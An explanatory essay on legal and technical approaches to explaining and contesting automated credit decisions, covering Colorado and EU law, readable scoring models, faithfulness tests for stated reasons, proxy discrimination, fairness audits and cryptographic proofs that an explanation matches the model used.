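From 1 January 2027, Colorado's amended AI law will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company may decline a request for human review (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

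A list of data is harder to slant than a list of reasons, because the bank does not choose which few items to report. An applicant could see from the list that the bank had her income wrong or had used her school. But she could not see how much either one mattered, and she might wrongly blame an item that the model had barely used.

### The European Union and the rule "actually applied"

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. For years it was unclear whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the person's case. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, notes that an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court accepted general information about how much weight a system gave to each factor.

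A model's overall weights can give an applicant a false impression. In Górski's example, a model gives income a weight of 50% overall, but one applicant's credit history decides her outcome. If the bank told her only the overall weights, she would probably conclude that her income was to blame, even though every number in the explanation was correct.

The EU's Court of Justice settled part of this dispute on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough.

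The phrase "actually applied" is the closest EU law comes to requiring faithful explanations. A surrogate model that matches most of a company's decisions but uses different features would not describe what the company applied. But the court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. That would be a counterfactual explanation, and a company can choose a true one that leaves out the effect of sex.

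Companies often argue that a full explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court held that a company that argues this must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. This could help expose a false reason, since the authority might see material that lets it compare the explanation with the model, but the applicant would have to bring a complaint first.

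The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only if the decision is based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, so the lender cannot always avoid the rules by having an employee approve the outcome.

Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive has a lower threshold, applying whenever a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and request a review. The directive required member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. It also limits the assessment to relevant and accurate information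 about the consumer's financial and economic circumstances, which should make it harder to justify using data from social networks.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers a wider range of decisions. It applies when a high-risk system contributed to a decision that had a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, and that person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act treats systems for recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk. Under its original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter from Article 86.

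Article 86 may not help borrowers at all, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski argues that the credit directive provides this right and that Article 86 therefore doesn't apply to credit scoring. On that reading, Article 86 would matter most to people such as job applicants, who have no equivalent of the credit directive.

Górski also finds the credit directive vague about what an explanation of the "logic" must contain. A bank might supply anything from a statement that it used AI to a mathematical description of the model. He expects lenders to provide the least that the law and the technology allow.

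### Can an explanation help someone overturn a decision?

Even an accurate explanation may give an applicant little basis for contesting the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* supports this claim with proofs about three kinds of explanation.

Suppose a woman is refused a loan, and a counterfactual explanation shows that someone almost identical to her would have got it. She objects that people so similar deserve the same decision. If she is right, one of the two decisions is a mistake, but the mistake might be approving the other person rather than refusing her. Her objection can also be wrong, since a bank may lawfully lend to an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old.

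LIME helps the applicant even less. It might report that asking for a larger loan would have raised her score, which seems absurd. If LIME's surrogate model fits well enough, this shows that the bank's model is wrong about some application close to hers, but not that the bank should have accepted hers. The paper reaches a similar conclusion about Anchors, a method that finds a short rule under which the model's decision nearly always stays the same.

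The paper recommends other kinds of evidence. The simplest is a mistake in the data. If a bank's records omit part of a woman's income, she can ask the bank to run the model again with the correct figure, and a different result gives her a strong case. She would need to see her data and have limited access to the model to test corrections. She could also offer facts that the model didn't use. For example, if software flags a student's essay as cheating, the student might produce the essay's version history.

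The third kind of evidence comes from training many models in the same way, changing only choices that have no single right answer, such as random seeds. If the models disagree about an applicant, then

$$P(\text{wrong decision})\ge\min(\text{share that approve},\ \text{share that refuse}).$$

Suppose 30 out of 100 equally good models approve an applicant and 70 refuse her. If her data justify approval, 70 models are wrong, and if her data justify refusal, 30 are wrong. So at least 30% of the models are wrong about her.

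This bound applies only to a model picked at random, before anyone knows what that model decided. Once the bank has refused her, the refusal may be correct and the 30 approvals mistaken. The disagreement shows that her result depended partly on arbitrary choices, which is a good reason for a person to review her case, but it doesn't show that she would have repaid the loan.

The paper argues that the GDPR may already entitle people to such evidence, because it lets them express their point of view and its recitals call on companies to correct inaccurate data and reduce errors. It concedes that training extra models and answering queries would be expensive and might expose trade secrets, but replies that a company that cannot support a challenge perhaps should not automate the decision. Courts have not yet adopted such a generous reading, and the judgment in C-203/22 stops well short of requiring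 a company to train a hundred models.

These proofs are about whether the bank judged an applicant's creditworthiness correctly. The paper sets aside objections based on discrimination, where explanations can be more useful. If a faithful explanation shows a woman that she would have got the loan if she were a man, she has grounds for a complaint whether or not she would have repaid it. But it is hard to get the bank to send her that explanation.

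### Explanation or justification?

Górski objects to technical explanations for a different reason, because they describe how a decision was made rather than what justifies it. People expect a judge to set out the facts and the law and show how they support the judgment, not to describe the firing of her neurons or how her mind wandered during the case. Górski thinks a bank should likewise explain why the refusal was reasonable under the law and the contract. The explanation might include weights and formulas, but it cannot consist of them alone.

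Górski draws partly on studies in which lawyers saw the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP. The lawyers were used to facts and chains of argument, and were unsure how to interpret passages in which software had highlighted the words that influenced a model's output. He also points out that a judge who relies on an expert witness may not simply write that the expert decided. A bank that buys its scores from an agency should likewise not be able to say only that the agency decided.

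His proposal would probably produce letters that are easier to understand and answer. But a justification alone has the weakness Lipton warned about. A bank could write an excellent one for a refusal its model made because of the applicant's race. A judge's reasons are useful even if they leave out her private motives, because a higher court can check whether the facts and the law support the result. But a discrimination claim often depends on what caused the decision, and a good argument for the result does not establish the cause.

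Górski thinks technical explanations can help engineers look for errors and bias, and he does not propose abandoning them. Such explanations and justifications could work together if a bank had to justify its refusal with reasons it had first checked against the model.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, partly defend the technical methods. They identified the properties an explanation needs to meet the AI Act's duties, including those in Article 86, and scored ten methods on each property from 1 to 5. SHAP scored 5 both for naming only features that influenced the output and for naming all of them, while LIME scored 2 on each. DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, scored 5 for naming only influential features but 1 for stability, meaning that similar cases may receive quite different explanations.

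These scores are judgements based on earlier literature, not measurements. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT propose initial scores and then revised every one, and they caution that a high total does not prove that a method complies with the law. They also give SHAP a perfect score for naming only influential features, which is too generous. The score is for exact SHAP values, but Huang and Marques-Silva showed that even these can assign importance to an irrelevant feature. A bank that chose SHAP because of this score could still give an applicant a reason that had nothing to do with her refusal.

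## Would a model simple enough to read remove the problem?

A bank would not need SHAP or LIME if its staff and applicants could read the model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that banks, courts and hospitals should use readable models instead of explaining complicated ones afterwards.

She first argues that if a surrogate matched the bank's model for every possible applicant, the bank could use the surrogate and discard the original. A surrogate that the bank keeps alongside a more complicated model must therefore be wrong for some applicants. If it matches 90% of decisions, it is wrong about one applicant in ten, and nobody can tell from a single letter whether its recipient is one of them.

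Rudin adds that an explanation can closely match a model's predictions and still use the wrong features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. A false explanation can therefore wrongly suggest discrimination as well as hide it.

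A readable model avoids both problems because its calculation is the explanation. Rudin also argues that such a model is often nearly as accurate as a more complex one when the data come in a table with meaningful columns, such as income and debt.

The point about fidelity applies to surrogates, which imitate a whole model. A counterfactual is a claim about only two applications, so it can be entirely true while the rest of the model stays hidden. Rudin's objection to counterfactuals, which Barocas and colleagues also raised, is that the bank doesn't know which change would be easiest for the applicant.

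### A score that an applicant can check

Rudin's group writes programs that produce short scores from data. In general terms, such a program looks for the model that minimises

$$\text{share of past cases it gets wrong}+\lambda\times\text{number of items in the model}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the program adds an item only if doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. One program, RiskSLIM, uses a smoother measure of error and restricts the points to whole numbers. It produced a five-item score for predicting whether a released prisoner would be arrested within three years. The score adds up to two points for prior arrests, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. A total of 1 means a 50% risk of arrest, and 3 means 88.1%.

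Here is an invented loan score of the same kind, applied to a woman who earns £30,000.

| Item | Points | Her application | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the last year | +2 | No | 0 |
| Debts above 40% of yearly income | +1 | £13,500, or 45% | +1 |
| Less than two years in current job | +1 | Three years | 0 |
| Lives in a certain district | +1 | Yes | +1 |
| Savings of at least three months' pay | −1 | No | 0 |

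| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% |

The bank refuses anyone whose risk exceeds 20%. She has two points, one for her debts and one for her district, which put her above that limit. She would have got the loan if she had cut her debts to £12,000, lived elsewhere or saved £7,500. Her job and payment record did not count against her. She can check all of this by hand.

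She can do so only if the bank sends her the whole score. If the bank sends only a reason, it can mention her debts and leave out the district, just as the bank that gave points for being male could mention only income. Rudin notes that even COMPAS, according to its documentation, would be readable if its owner did not keep it secret.

Publishing a score might help people game it. In Lipton's example, borrowers improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. Rudin answers that a good score should reward only changes that make someone more creditworthy. That aim is sound, but Lipton's example concerns scores lenders already use.

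Short reasons can also come from a long model. Rudin describes a list of rules, such as "at least one recent delinquency AND high percentage of delinquent trades", any one of which is enough for a refusal. The bank could have hundreds of rules and show the applicant only the one that applied to her, and that rule would be a complete reason for the refusal. But if two rules applied, the bank could choose which one to show, and she might fix that problem and still be refused under the other.

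### The early evidence on accuracy

Rudin's best-known evidence is a model for predicting arrest within two years, which a program called CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The short list predicts no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet it and the short list had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms on the Florida data. The short list also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error ($1-0.99^{130}$).

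These rules explicitly use sex as an input. They predict an arrest for a 19-year-old man but not for a 19-year-old woman when neither has a record, and anyone who reads the rules can see this and object. Rudin describes this input as optional.

COMPAS is a weak benchmark because experts designed it by hand instead of training it on data. Matching it with three rules shows that its complexity added little, but doesn't show that three rules can match the best available model. Rudin also cites studies in which readable methods predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine learning.

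Rudin gives the example of a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. She reports that readable models performed just as well as black boxes on the contest data, and her own team won a prize with an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature.

Her theoretical explanation is that a limited dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. If that set of models is large and varied, it probably includes a readable one. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular bank's data.

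### How readable models compare now

The models that compete with readable ones have improved since 2018. The most accurate programs for predicting from tables of data are now often tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on a large number of tables, many of them synthetic. The bank gives the model its past loans and the new applications together, and the model predicts the outcomes without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) calls the workings of these models opaque, although it reports some interpretable structure inside one of them.

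*TabAbax* (2026), a technical report from November, includes results for 99 methods on the 51 datasets in the TabArena benchmark. The last column below uses a measure that *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines. For each dataset, it is the percentage by which the lowest error any method achieved was below the given method's error.

| Method | Average rank | Average shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 6.2 | 4.4% |
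| XGBoost (many decision trees), tuned | 43.9 | 17.8% |
| EBM, an additive model, tuned | 55.0 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost, default settings | 59.8 | 20.8% |
| Linear model, tuned | 80.1 | 33.8% |

The additive model does about as well as XGBoost with default settings and slightly worse than tuned XGBoost. Rudin's claim therefore still roughly holds for additive models against the boosted trees she had in mind, but not, on average, against the new foundation models. Plain linear models were already far behind in *TabArena* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark. The foundation models' better performance also weakens her theoretical argument, because when the best model improves, fewer simple models come close to it.

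Additive models did better in another recent comparison. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built one that ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on 300 datasets. They also tested it on cases unlike any in its training data, as when a lender starts serving a new type of customer. Its accuracy fell less than that of LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree program. But their model includes a term for every pair of features, so with 20 features a reader would have to study 190 pairs as well as 20 separate curves.

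*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. Its main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. That chance averaged 76.4% for the foundation model TabPFN-3, 75.0% for the boosted-tree program CatBoost and 71.5% for logistic regression. TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets.

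On average, 62% of the people logistic regression flagged as likely defaulters did not default, compared with 54% for TabPFN-3, which also correctly flagged slightly more of the people who did default. The researchers set the cut-offs to maximise a statistical score, so a bank's own figures would differ. Still, some applicants who would have repaid might be refused under the readable model, with an accurate reason, but approved under the opaque one. Lipton warned against giving up predictive power for transparency without a good justification.

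A good readable score would probably lose less accuracy than this comparison suggests. Baesens and colleagues did not test additive models or scorecards. Credit scorecards usually divide features such as the age of an account into bands, which lets a points system follow patterns that a straight line misses. Logistic regression also predicted the overall default rate almost exactly, while TabPFN-3 underestimated it on every dataset, by 1.4 percentage points on average.

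The gap may also shrink if foundation models learn to produce readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes an early attempt, GAMformer, which estimates the curves of an additive model for a new table in one step.

### When a simple model is hard to read

Lipton disputed that some types of model are inherently readable. A linear model with thousands of features, a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Linear models may also need elaborately constructed features to match a neural network's accuracy, and their weights then apply to features few people understand.

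Koike (2026), in *BAM*, similarly complains that the curves in additive models such as EBM can be too irregular for a practitioner to compare with what is known about the subject. Koike's alternative adds up a few smooth hills and dips, each depending on at most two features. The accuracy lost by using a simpler model varies a great deal between tasks. In predicting diabetes, a linear model scored 0.825 on a scale where 1 is perfect, Koike's model 0.824 and the full version of EBM 0.831. In predicting bicycle rentals, where the effect of one feature depends heavily on another, the typical error was 142 rentals for the linear model, 66 for Koike's and 49 for the full version of EBM.

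Even a short model can mislead someone who takes a feature's weight as proof that the feature causes the outcome. Lipton observes that vaccination may appear to raise or lower flu risk depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age. These invented figures show how.

| | Vaccinated people who get flu | Unvaccinated people who get flu |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
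| Younger | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

A linear model that predicts risk from vaccination alone adds 1.2 percentage points for being vaccinated, because most of the vaccinated people are old. If the model also includes age, it subtracts 6 points for being vaccinated. Both weights correctly describe what their model computes, but a patient who took the first as advice would avoid a vaccine that halves the risk.

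Rudin accepts that when features are correlated, very different models can be equally accurate. She considers this an advantage, because an expert can choose the most readable one. But a bank could use the same freedom to choose the model whose reasons look best, a risk Bordt and colleagues warned about with black boxes. If the bank publishes its scoring model, outsiders can at least see which one it chose.

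### Text and images

The items in a points score must mean something to the reader, and a single pixel or word often doesn't. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who created LIME, made a broader objection in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They accepted that readable models are sometimes as accurate as others, but called a restriction to them "often a severe limitation".

For images, Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. The network adds up these similarities to reach its answer, so they are part of the calculation rather than an explanation produced afterwards. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. However, the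 network also learns what counts as similar, so a viewer can see which parts it matched without knowing why it rated them as similar.

An employer could make résumé screening readable by having people or software turn each résumé into a few items, such as years of experience, and then scoring those items. If a language model did the conversion, a reader could see how the items produced the score but not how the model judged each item.

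### The legal case against after-the-fact reasons

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, apply a similar argument to law. They argue that a legal duty to explain makes sense only if explanations can guide people's actions, disclose the actual reasons for a decision, and help people judge whether anyone deserves blame. They think post-hoc explanations often fail to do this because they are not unique, not sincere and produced after the fact. They call post-hoc methods "insincere-by-design" because a program can construct a plausible account of an output without reporting what produced it.

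The phrase suits surrogates and verbal justifications better than it suits some other post-hoc methods. When the bank confirms a counterfactual by running the model again, it has identified a change that would have altered the decision, even though it computed the counterfactual afterwards. Blame also depends partly on facts that no model contains. The loan score above shows that the district counted, but the applicant would have to ask the people who built the score why they included the district.

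Babic and Cohen prefer readable models where they are suitable, but acknowledge that a law requiring such models would sometimes force people to use a less accurate system, for example in medicine. They think lawmakers should choose openly between readability and accuracy instead of pretending that post-hoc explanations avoid the choice. Rudin wrote that she had never found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. The 2026 comparisons support Babic and Cohen on average, but only a test on a lender's own data can show how much accuracy, if any, that lender would lose by using a readable model.

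Rudin suggested banning black boxes wherever a readable model performs equally well. A lender could escape such a ban by showing that its black box was even slightly more accurate. She also made a weaker proposal, that anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate readable models were on the same task. This would suit the present evidence better because it would show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using a readable model.

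### A readable proxy

A feature can still act as a proxy for race when the score is readable, just as it can when race is deleted from the data. If the district matched the minority group nine times in ten, as in the earlier example, then among people with exactly one point from the other items, the bank would refuse 90% of the minority and 10% of everyone else, and every letter would give the true reason.

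A readable model makes this easier to challenge. A regulator can see the item, ask the bank to justify it, and have the bank rebuild the score without it to measure how much accuracy is lost. But readers may not notice the problem without help, as Goyal and colleagues found when they showed people accurate charts of a model that used applicants' colleges.

An item's meaning may also be unclear from its name. An applicant could find "cohort default rate", the variable in the Earnest case, in a published score, see exactly how many points it took off her total, and still not know that it referred to the debts of other people who had attended her school.

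## How can a stated reason be tested before it is given?

A bank that keeps a complex model can still check a reason before it sends the letter, because it can run the model as often as it likes. The simplest check is to change the feature the letter names and see whether the decision changes, then do the same with features the letter leaves out.

Suppose a woman's debts are 45% of her income, she lives in a certain district, and her refusal letter says her debts were too high. The table shows how two invented models would respond to altered versions of her application. The district-only model refuses everyone in the district and ignores debts. The either-or model refuses anyone who lives in the district or has debts above 40% of income.

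| Application | District-only model | Either-or model |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | Refused | Refused |
| Debts cut to 30% of income | Refused | Refused |
| Address outside the district | Approved | Refused |
| Both changes | Approved | Approved |

Neither model approves her loan when her debts are cut, so the stated reason fails the first step both times. Yet the reason is false only for the district-only model, where changing her address reveals the real reason. It is true for the either-or model, because her debts would have ruled her out at any address. The bank can tell these cases apart by keeping her debts at 45% and varying everything else. The either-or model refuses every such application, while the district-only model approves some.

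Real rules often overlap like this. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives a test case from US public housing, where a family can't be admitted if it has net assets above $100,000 or owns a suitable home. Both rules applied to one family, and a language model told it that its assets were too high. If the family had reduced its assets and reapplied, it would have been turned away again because of the home.

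Acting on one true reason can reverse a refusal only if that reason shares a feature with every other reason for the refusal. Arunkumar V checked every possible application under seven sets of rules, three of them for US benefits. Several reasons applied in 70% of the possible refusals for food assistance and 96% of those for public housing. Under six of the seven sets of rules, acting on a single reason was not enough in at least 95% of the refusals that had several. These figures count every combination of facts equally, so they do not describe real applicants.

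Checking only whether a stated reason is correct doesn't show whether acting on it would work. When Arunkumar V asked language models to judge whether the stated reasons were correct, they passed nearly every explanation. A strong model did catch the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Asking for all the reasons helped every open model that had room to improve. But a longer list can never do worse on this test, so a bank could pass by naming every factor.

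The test also works when the stated reason is that something was missing. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), a language model chose between options described in short profiles and named what a rejected one lacked. The researchers added the missing fact to the profile, whether or not it was true, and asked the model to choose again. In one case, the model then chose the film it had rejected and cited the added sentence. An employer could test the stated reason for rejecting a résumé the same way.

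LIME and SHAP often do badly on such tests. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) describes changing only a highly ranked feature, then everything except that feature. Highly ranked features were often neither necessary for the decision nor sufficient for it. On German credit data, changing all three top features still did not reverse every decision. The rankings still had some value, since higher-ranked features tended to be more necessary. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) also found that SHAP's top features could fail to explain a prediction, and that a ranking designed around sufficiency did better with the same number of features.

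### When the tests conflict

Two reasonable tests can disagree about which explanation is better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare several, including these two:

$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

Here $s$ is the model's probability for its decision, $x^{R}$ is the application with only the named features, and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the application without them. A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, because the named features support the decision by themselves, and a high comprehensiveness score, because the probability falls without them.

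Suppose a model gives an applicant a 90% probability of refusal, based on her debts, her district and her time in her job. The probability is 60% when the model uses only her debts and 30% when it uses only her district, so debts score better on sufficiency. Removing her debts lowers the probability to 80%, while removing her district lowers it to 60%, so the district scores better on comprehensiveness. A bank that preferred to cite debts could report only the sufficiency test.

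Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of the explanation should determine such choices. They examined a US bank's proposed procedure that uses averaged Shapley values to select the reasons in adverse action notices. They concluded that the rules and purpose of the notices justify some of the procedure's choices but leave others open. Until a regulator settles those, the bank should at least choose its test before seeing the results.

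### Features that cannot change alone

A bank can change one item on a form and keep the rest fixed, but in life other items may change too. Suppose a model adds two points for each year an applicant has held an account and subtracts three for each year of age above 50. A 58-year-old who has held an account for seven years misses the cut-off by eight points. If the bank changes only her account history on the form, to 12 years, she gains ten points and passes. If she waits five years, she also turns 63, loses 15 points for her age and misses by 13.

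Both results are correct. The altered form shows that account history counted in the decision, and the five-year wait shows that advice to build a longer history would not work. The bank should therefore change one feature alone to find out what the model used, and include the other changes that would follow to find out what would help. Changing one feature alone can describe a person who could not exist, as LIME's altered copies sometimes do.

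*ReasonX* (2026) describes a program that takes links between features into account when the user supplies them as constraints. In a demonstration using census data in place of credit applications, adding a constraint left only one rule describing how the applicant could succeed. The program reads its rules from a decision tree. For other kinds of model, it uses a surrogate tree, so the rule may be wrong about the real model.

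### Responsiveness scores

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, turned the intervention test into a number. For an applicant $x$ whom the model has refused, the score of feature $j$ is

$$\mu_j(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x+a)=\text{approved}\mid a\in A_j(x)\bigr),$$

where $A_j(x)$ contains every feasible change to that feature, along with any changes that follow from it. The score is the share of those changes that would reverse the decision.

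In one example, a model refuses a 24-year-old applicant with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would get her approved, so the guarantor feature scores 1. She cannot change her age, so age scores 0.

Cheon and colleagues applied this to three public lending datasets. They built letters from the four features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest, then checked whether changing any one of the four could get the applicant approved. The table gives the results for logistic regression, as percentages of refused applicants.

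| Dataset | No single change would help | LIME named nothing that would help | SHAP named nothing that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity loans | 59.0% | 92.7% | 77.3% |
| German credit | 25.8% | 91.7% | 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 27.6% | 65.5% | 46.8% |

The first column is needed to judge the other two, because no method can identify a helpful feature where none exists. On the FICO data, 41% of refused applicants could have succeeded by changing one feature. SHAP identified such a feature for a little over half of them, and LIME for fewer than one in five. Another 36.8% would have had to change several features together, and 22.2% could not have succeeded whatever they changed. A letter that suggests otherwise could lead someone in that last group to waste years of effort.

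Leaving out features that nobody can change, such as age, improved the explanations only slightly on the FICO data. For 70.3% of refused applicants, SHAP still identified no feature that would help if changed. Letters based on responsiveness scores listed only features that would help, but they do so by design. They also went only to people whom a single change could help, so the bank would need a different notice for everyone else.

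A responsive feature can still mislead someone who does not know how far to change it, or in which direction. One applicant in the tests was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her at 66%, rejected her at 55%, and approved her again below about 50%. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month, and the only change to his income that would have got him approved was a drop of at least $581. In this test, fewer than 7% of SHAP and LIME explanations included a feature that would help if changed in the direction most people would expect, and would keep helping at any value past some threshold.

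The score also depends on which changes the program counts as feasible. Suppose an applicant earns £30,000 and needs to earn £45,000. If the program allows raises to any income up to £50,000, a quarter of the possible raises are large enough, so income scores 0.25. If it allows raises to any income up to £1 million, income scores 0.98. Cheon and colleagues used only constraints that nobody could dispute, so a positive score does not show that a particular person can make the change.

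A more serious limitation for this subject is that the score measures what could help the applicant rather than what counted against her. Her sex scores zero because she cannot change it, so letters based on the score would hide direct discrimination. Counterfactuals limited to changeable features have the same problem. Cheon and colleagues leave detecting such discrimination to separate audits.

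### Tracing a proxy with logic

Sonna and Grastien use logic to connect an innocent-looking reason to a protected attribute. They start from a minimal sufficient set, of the kind used earlier to define relevant features. To find one, their program starts with every fact in the application and tries removing them one at a time. It puts a fact back if some possible applicant who shares the remaining facts would get a different decision. For one woman in their simplified German credit data, this reduced ten facts to four: her age, account balance, loan duration and loan purpose. Removing facts in a different order can give a different set.

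They then add background knowledge, written $K$, which is a list of constraints that real people satisfy. A feature $q$ is a proxy for a protected attribute $p$ if there is some context $\Phi$, mentioning neither of them, in which

$$K,\Phi\not\models(p=\nu_p)\qquad\text{but}\qquad K,\Phi,(q=\nu_q)\models(p=\nu_p).$$

The person's sex can be determined from the context and the feature together, but not from the context alone. At least one real person must also fit the description.

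In Sonna and Grastien's example, the model rates a man called Yahya as a good credit risk. The explanation cites his age, savings, loan duration, marital status (single) and loan purpose (buying a car). It does not mention his sex. But the dataset contained no single women borrowing to buy a car, so his marital status and loan purpose together imply that he is male, though neither would alone. Because the explanation could apply only to men, Sonna and Grastien call it a factor of proxy discrimination.

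The result is only as reliable as the background knowledge. The rule holds in this dataset but not in general, because single women do borrow to buy cars. A bank that used it could draw the wrong conclusion about the next applicant. Sonna and Grastien prove that the method can never find a proxy if the background knowledge doesn't mention the protected attribute. A bank could therefore ensure that the method finds no proxy for sex by leaving sex out of the background knowledge.

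The definition also requires certainty. In the earlier example, nine in ten residents of a district belonged to a minority. Living there would not count as a proxy, because one resident in ten is an exception. A looser rule would count it as a proxy, but somebody would have to decide how many exceptions to allow.

An explanation that applies only to men does not prove that the model treats women worse. Sonna and Grastien looked for an equivalent explanation for women and found one with the same age, savings and loan duration but a different marital status. It led to the same good rating, so they judged Yahya's decision fair. Somebody must decide which men and women count as equivalent for this comparison. The demonstration used a very small neural network and reduced every feature to yes or no, so it does not show how well the method would work on a bank's full model.

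### Comparing outcomes between groups

An auditor can look for discrimination without reading any explanations. Popoola and Sheppard list the standard measures. Statistical parity requires the same approval rate in each group. Equalized odds requires each group to have the same approval rate among people who would repay, and separately among people who would not. These invented figures cover 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

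| | Approved, among those who would repay | Approved, among those who would default | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 630 of 700 (90%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 69.0% |
| Women | 525 of 700 (75%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 58.5% |

The model fails both measures. Approving women at the men's rate would have given loans to another 105 women who would have repaid. The audit detects this gap regardless of which features the model used or what reasons the bank gave in its letters, so it can expose a proxy that a true but incomplete reason would hide.

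But the audit cannot show why any particular woman was refused. The bank turned down 175 women who would have repaid, and it would have turned down 70 of them even at the men's rate. The table does not show which women are the other 105. The auditor also needs to know each applicant's sex and whether they would have repaid, which is hard to learn about people who never got a loan.

Failing a fairness measure does not always mean that the model is flawed. If the groups default at different rates, a model generally cannot satisfy statistical parity, equalized odds and calibration (a predicted risk of, say, 20% is correct in each group) together. An auditor therefore has to decide which measure matters most.

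A model can also pass a test and still treat people differently. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two applicants who differ only in their group and both get loans. The model counts one applicant's debts more heavily against her and the other's income more heavily in his favor. If both had slightly more debt, the model might refuse her but still approve him. Equal approval rates would not reveal this difference, so an auditor has to submit paired applications at different levels of debt and income.

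### Proving which model produced the explanation

An applicant cannot normally tell whether the bank explained the model it used to refuse her or one that looks better. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with cryptography. The bank first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the model's internal numbers without revealing them. If the bank later changes the model, the new version will not match the string.

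For each applicant, the bank then supplies the decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone check that a calculation was correct without seeing the private data behind it. The bank's proof confirms that the committed model made the decision and that LIME was run on the same model with the agreed settings. The bank cannot keep trying random seeds until it likes the result, because the altered copies depend on two random numbers, one that the bank fixed in advance and one from the applicant.

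Proofs of this kind are slow to produce, so the system avoids repeating all of LIME's work. To check the fitted line $w$, for example, it uses the inequality

$$\ell(w)-\ell(w^*)\le \ell(w)-g(u,v)\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $\ell$ is the error that LIME tries to minimise, $w^*$ is the best possible line, and $g(u,v)$ is an easily calculated lower limit on the error. If the error of the bank's line is within $\varepsilon$ of that limit, it must also be within $\varepsilon$ of the best line's error, so the bank's line can be checked without finding the best one again.

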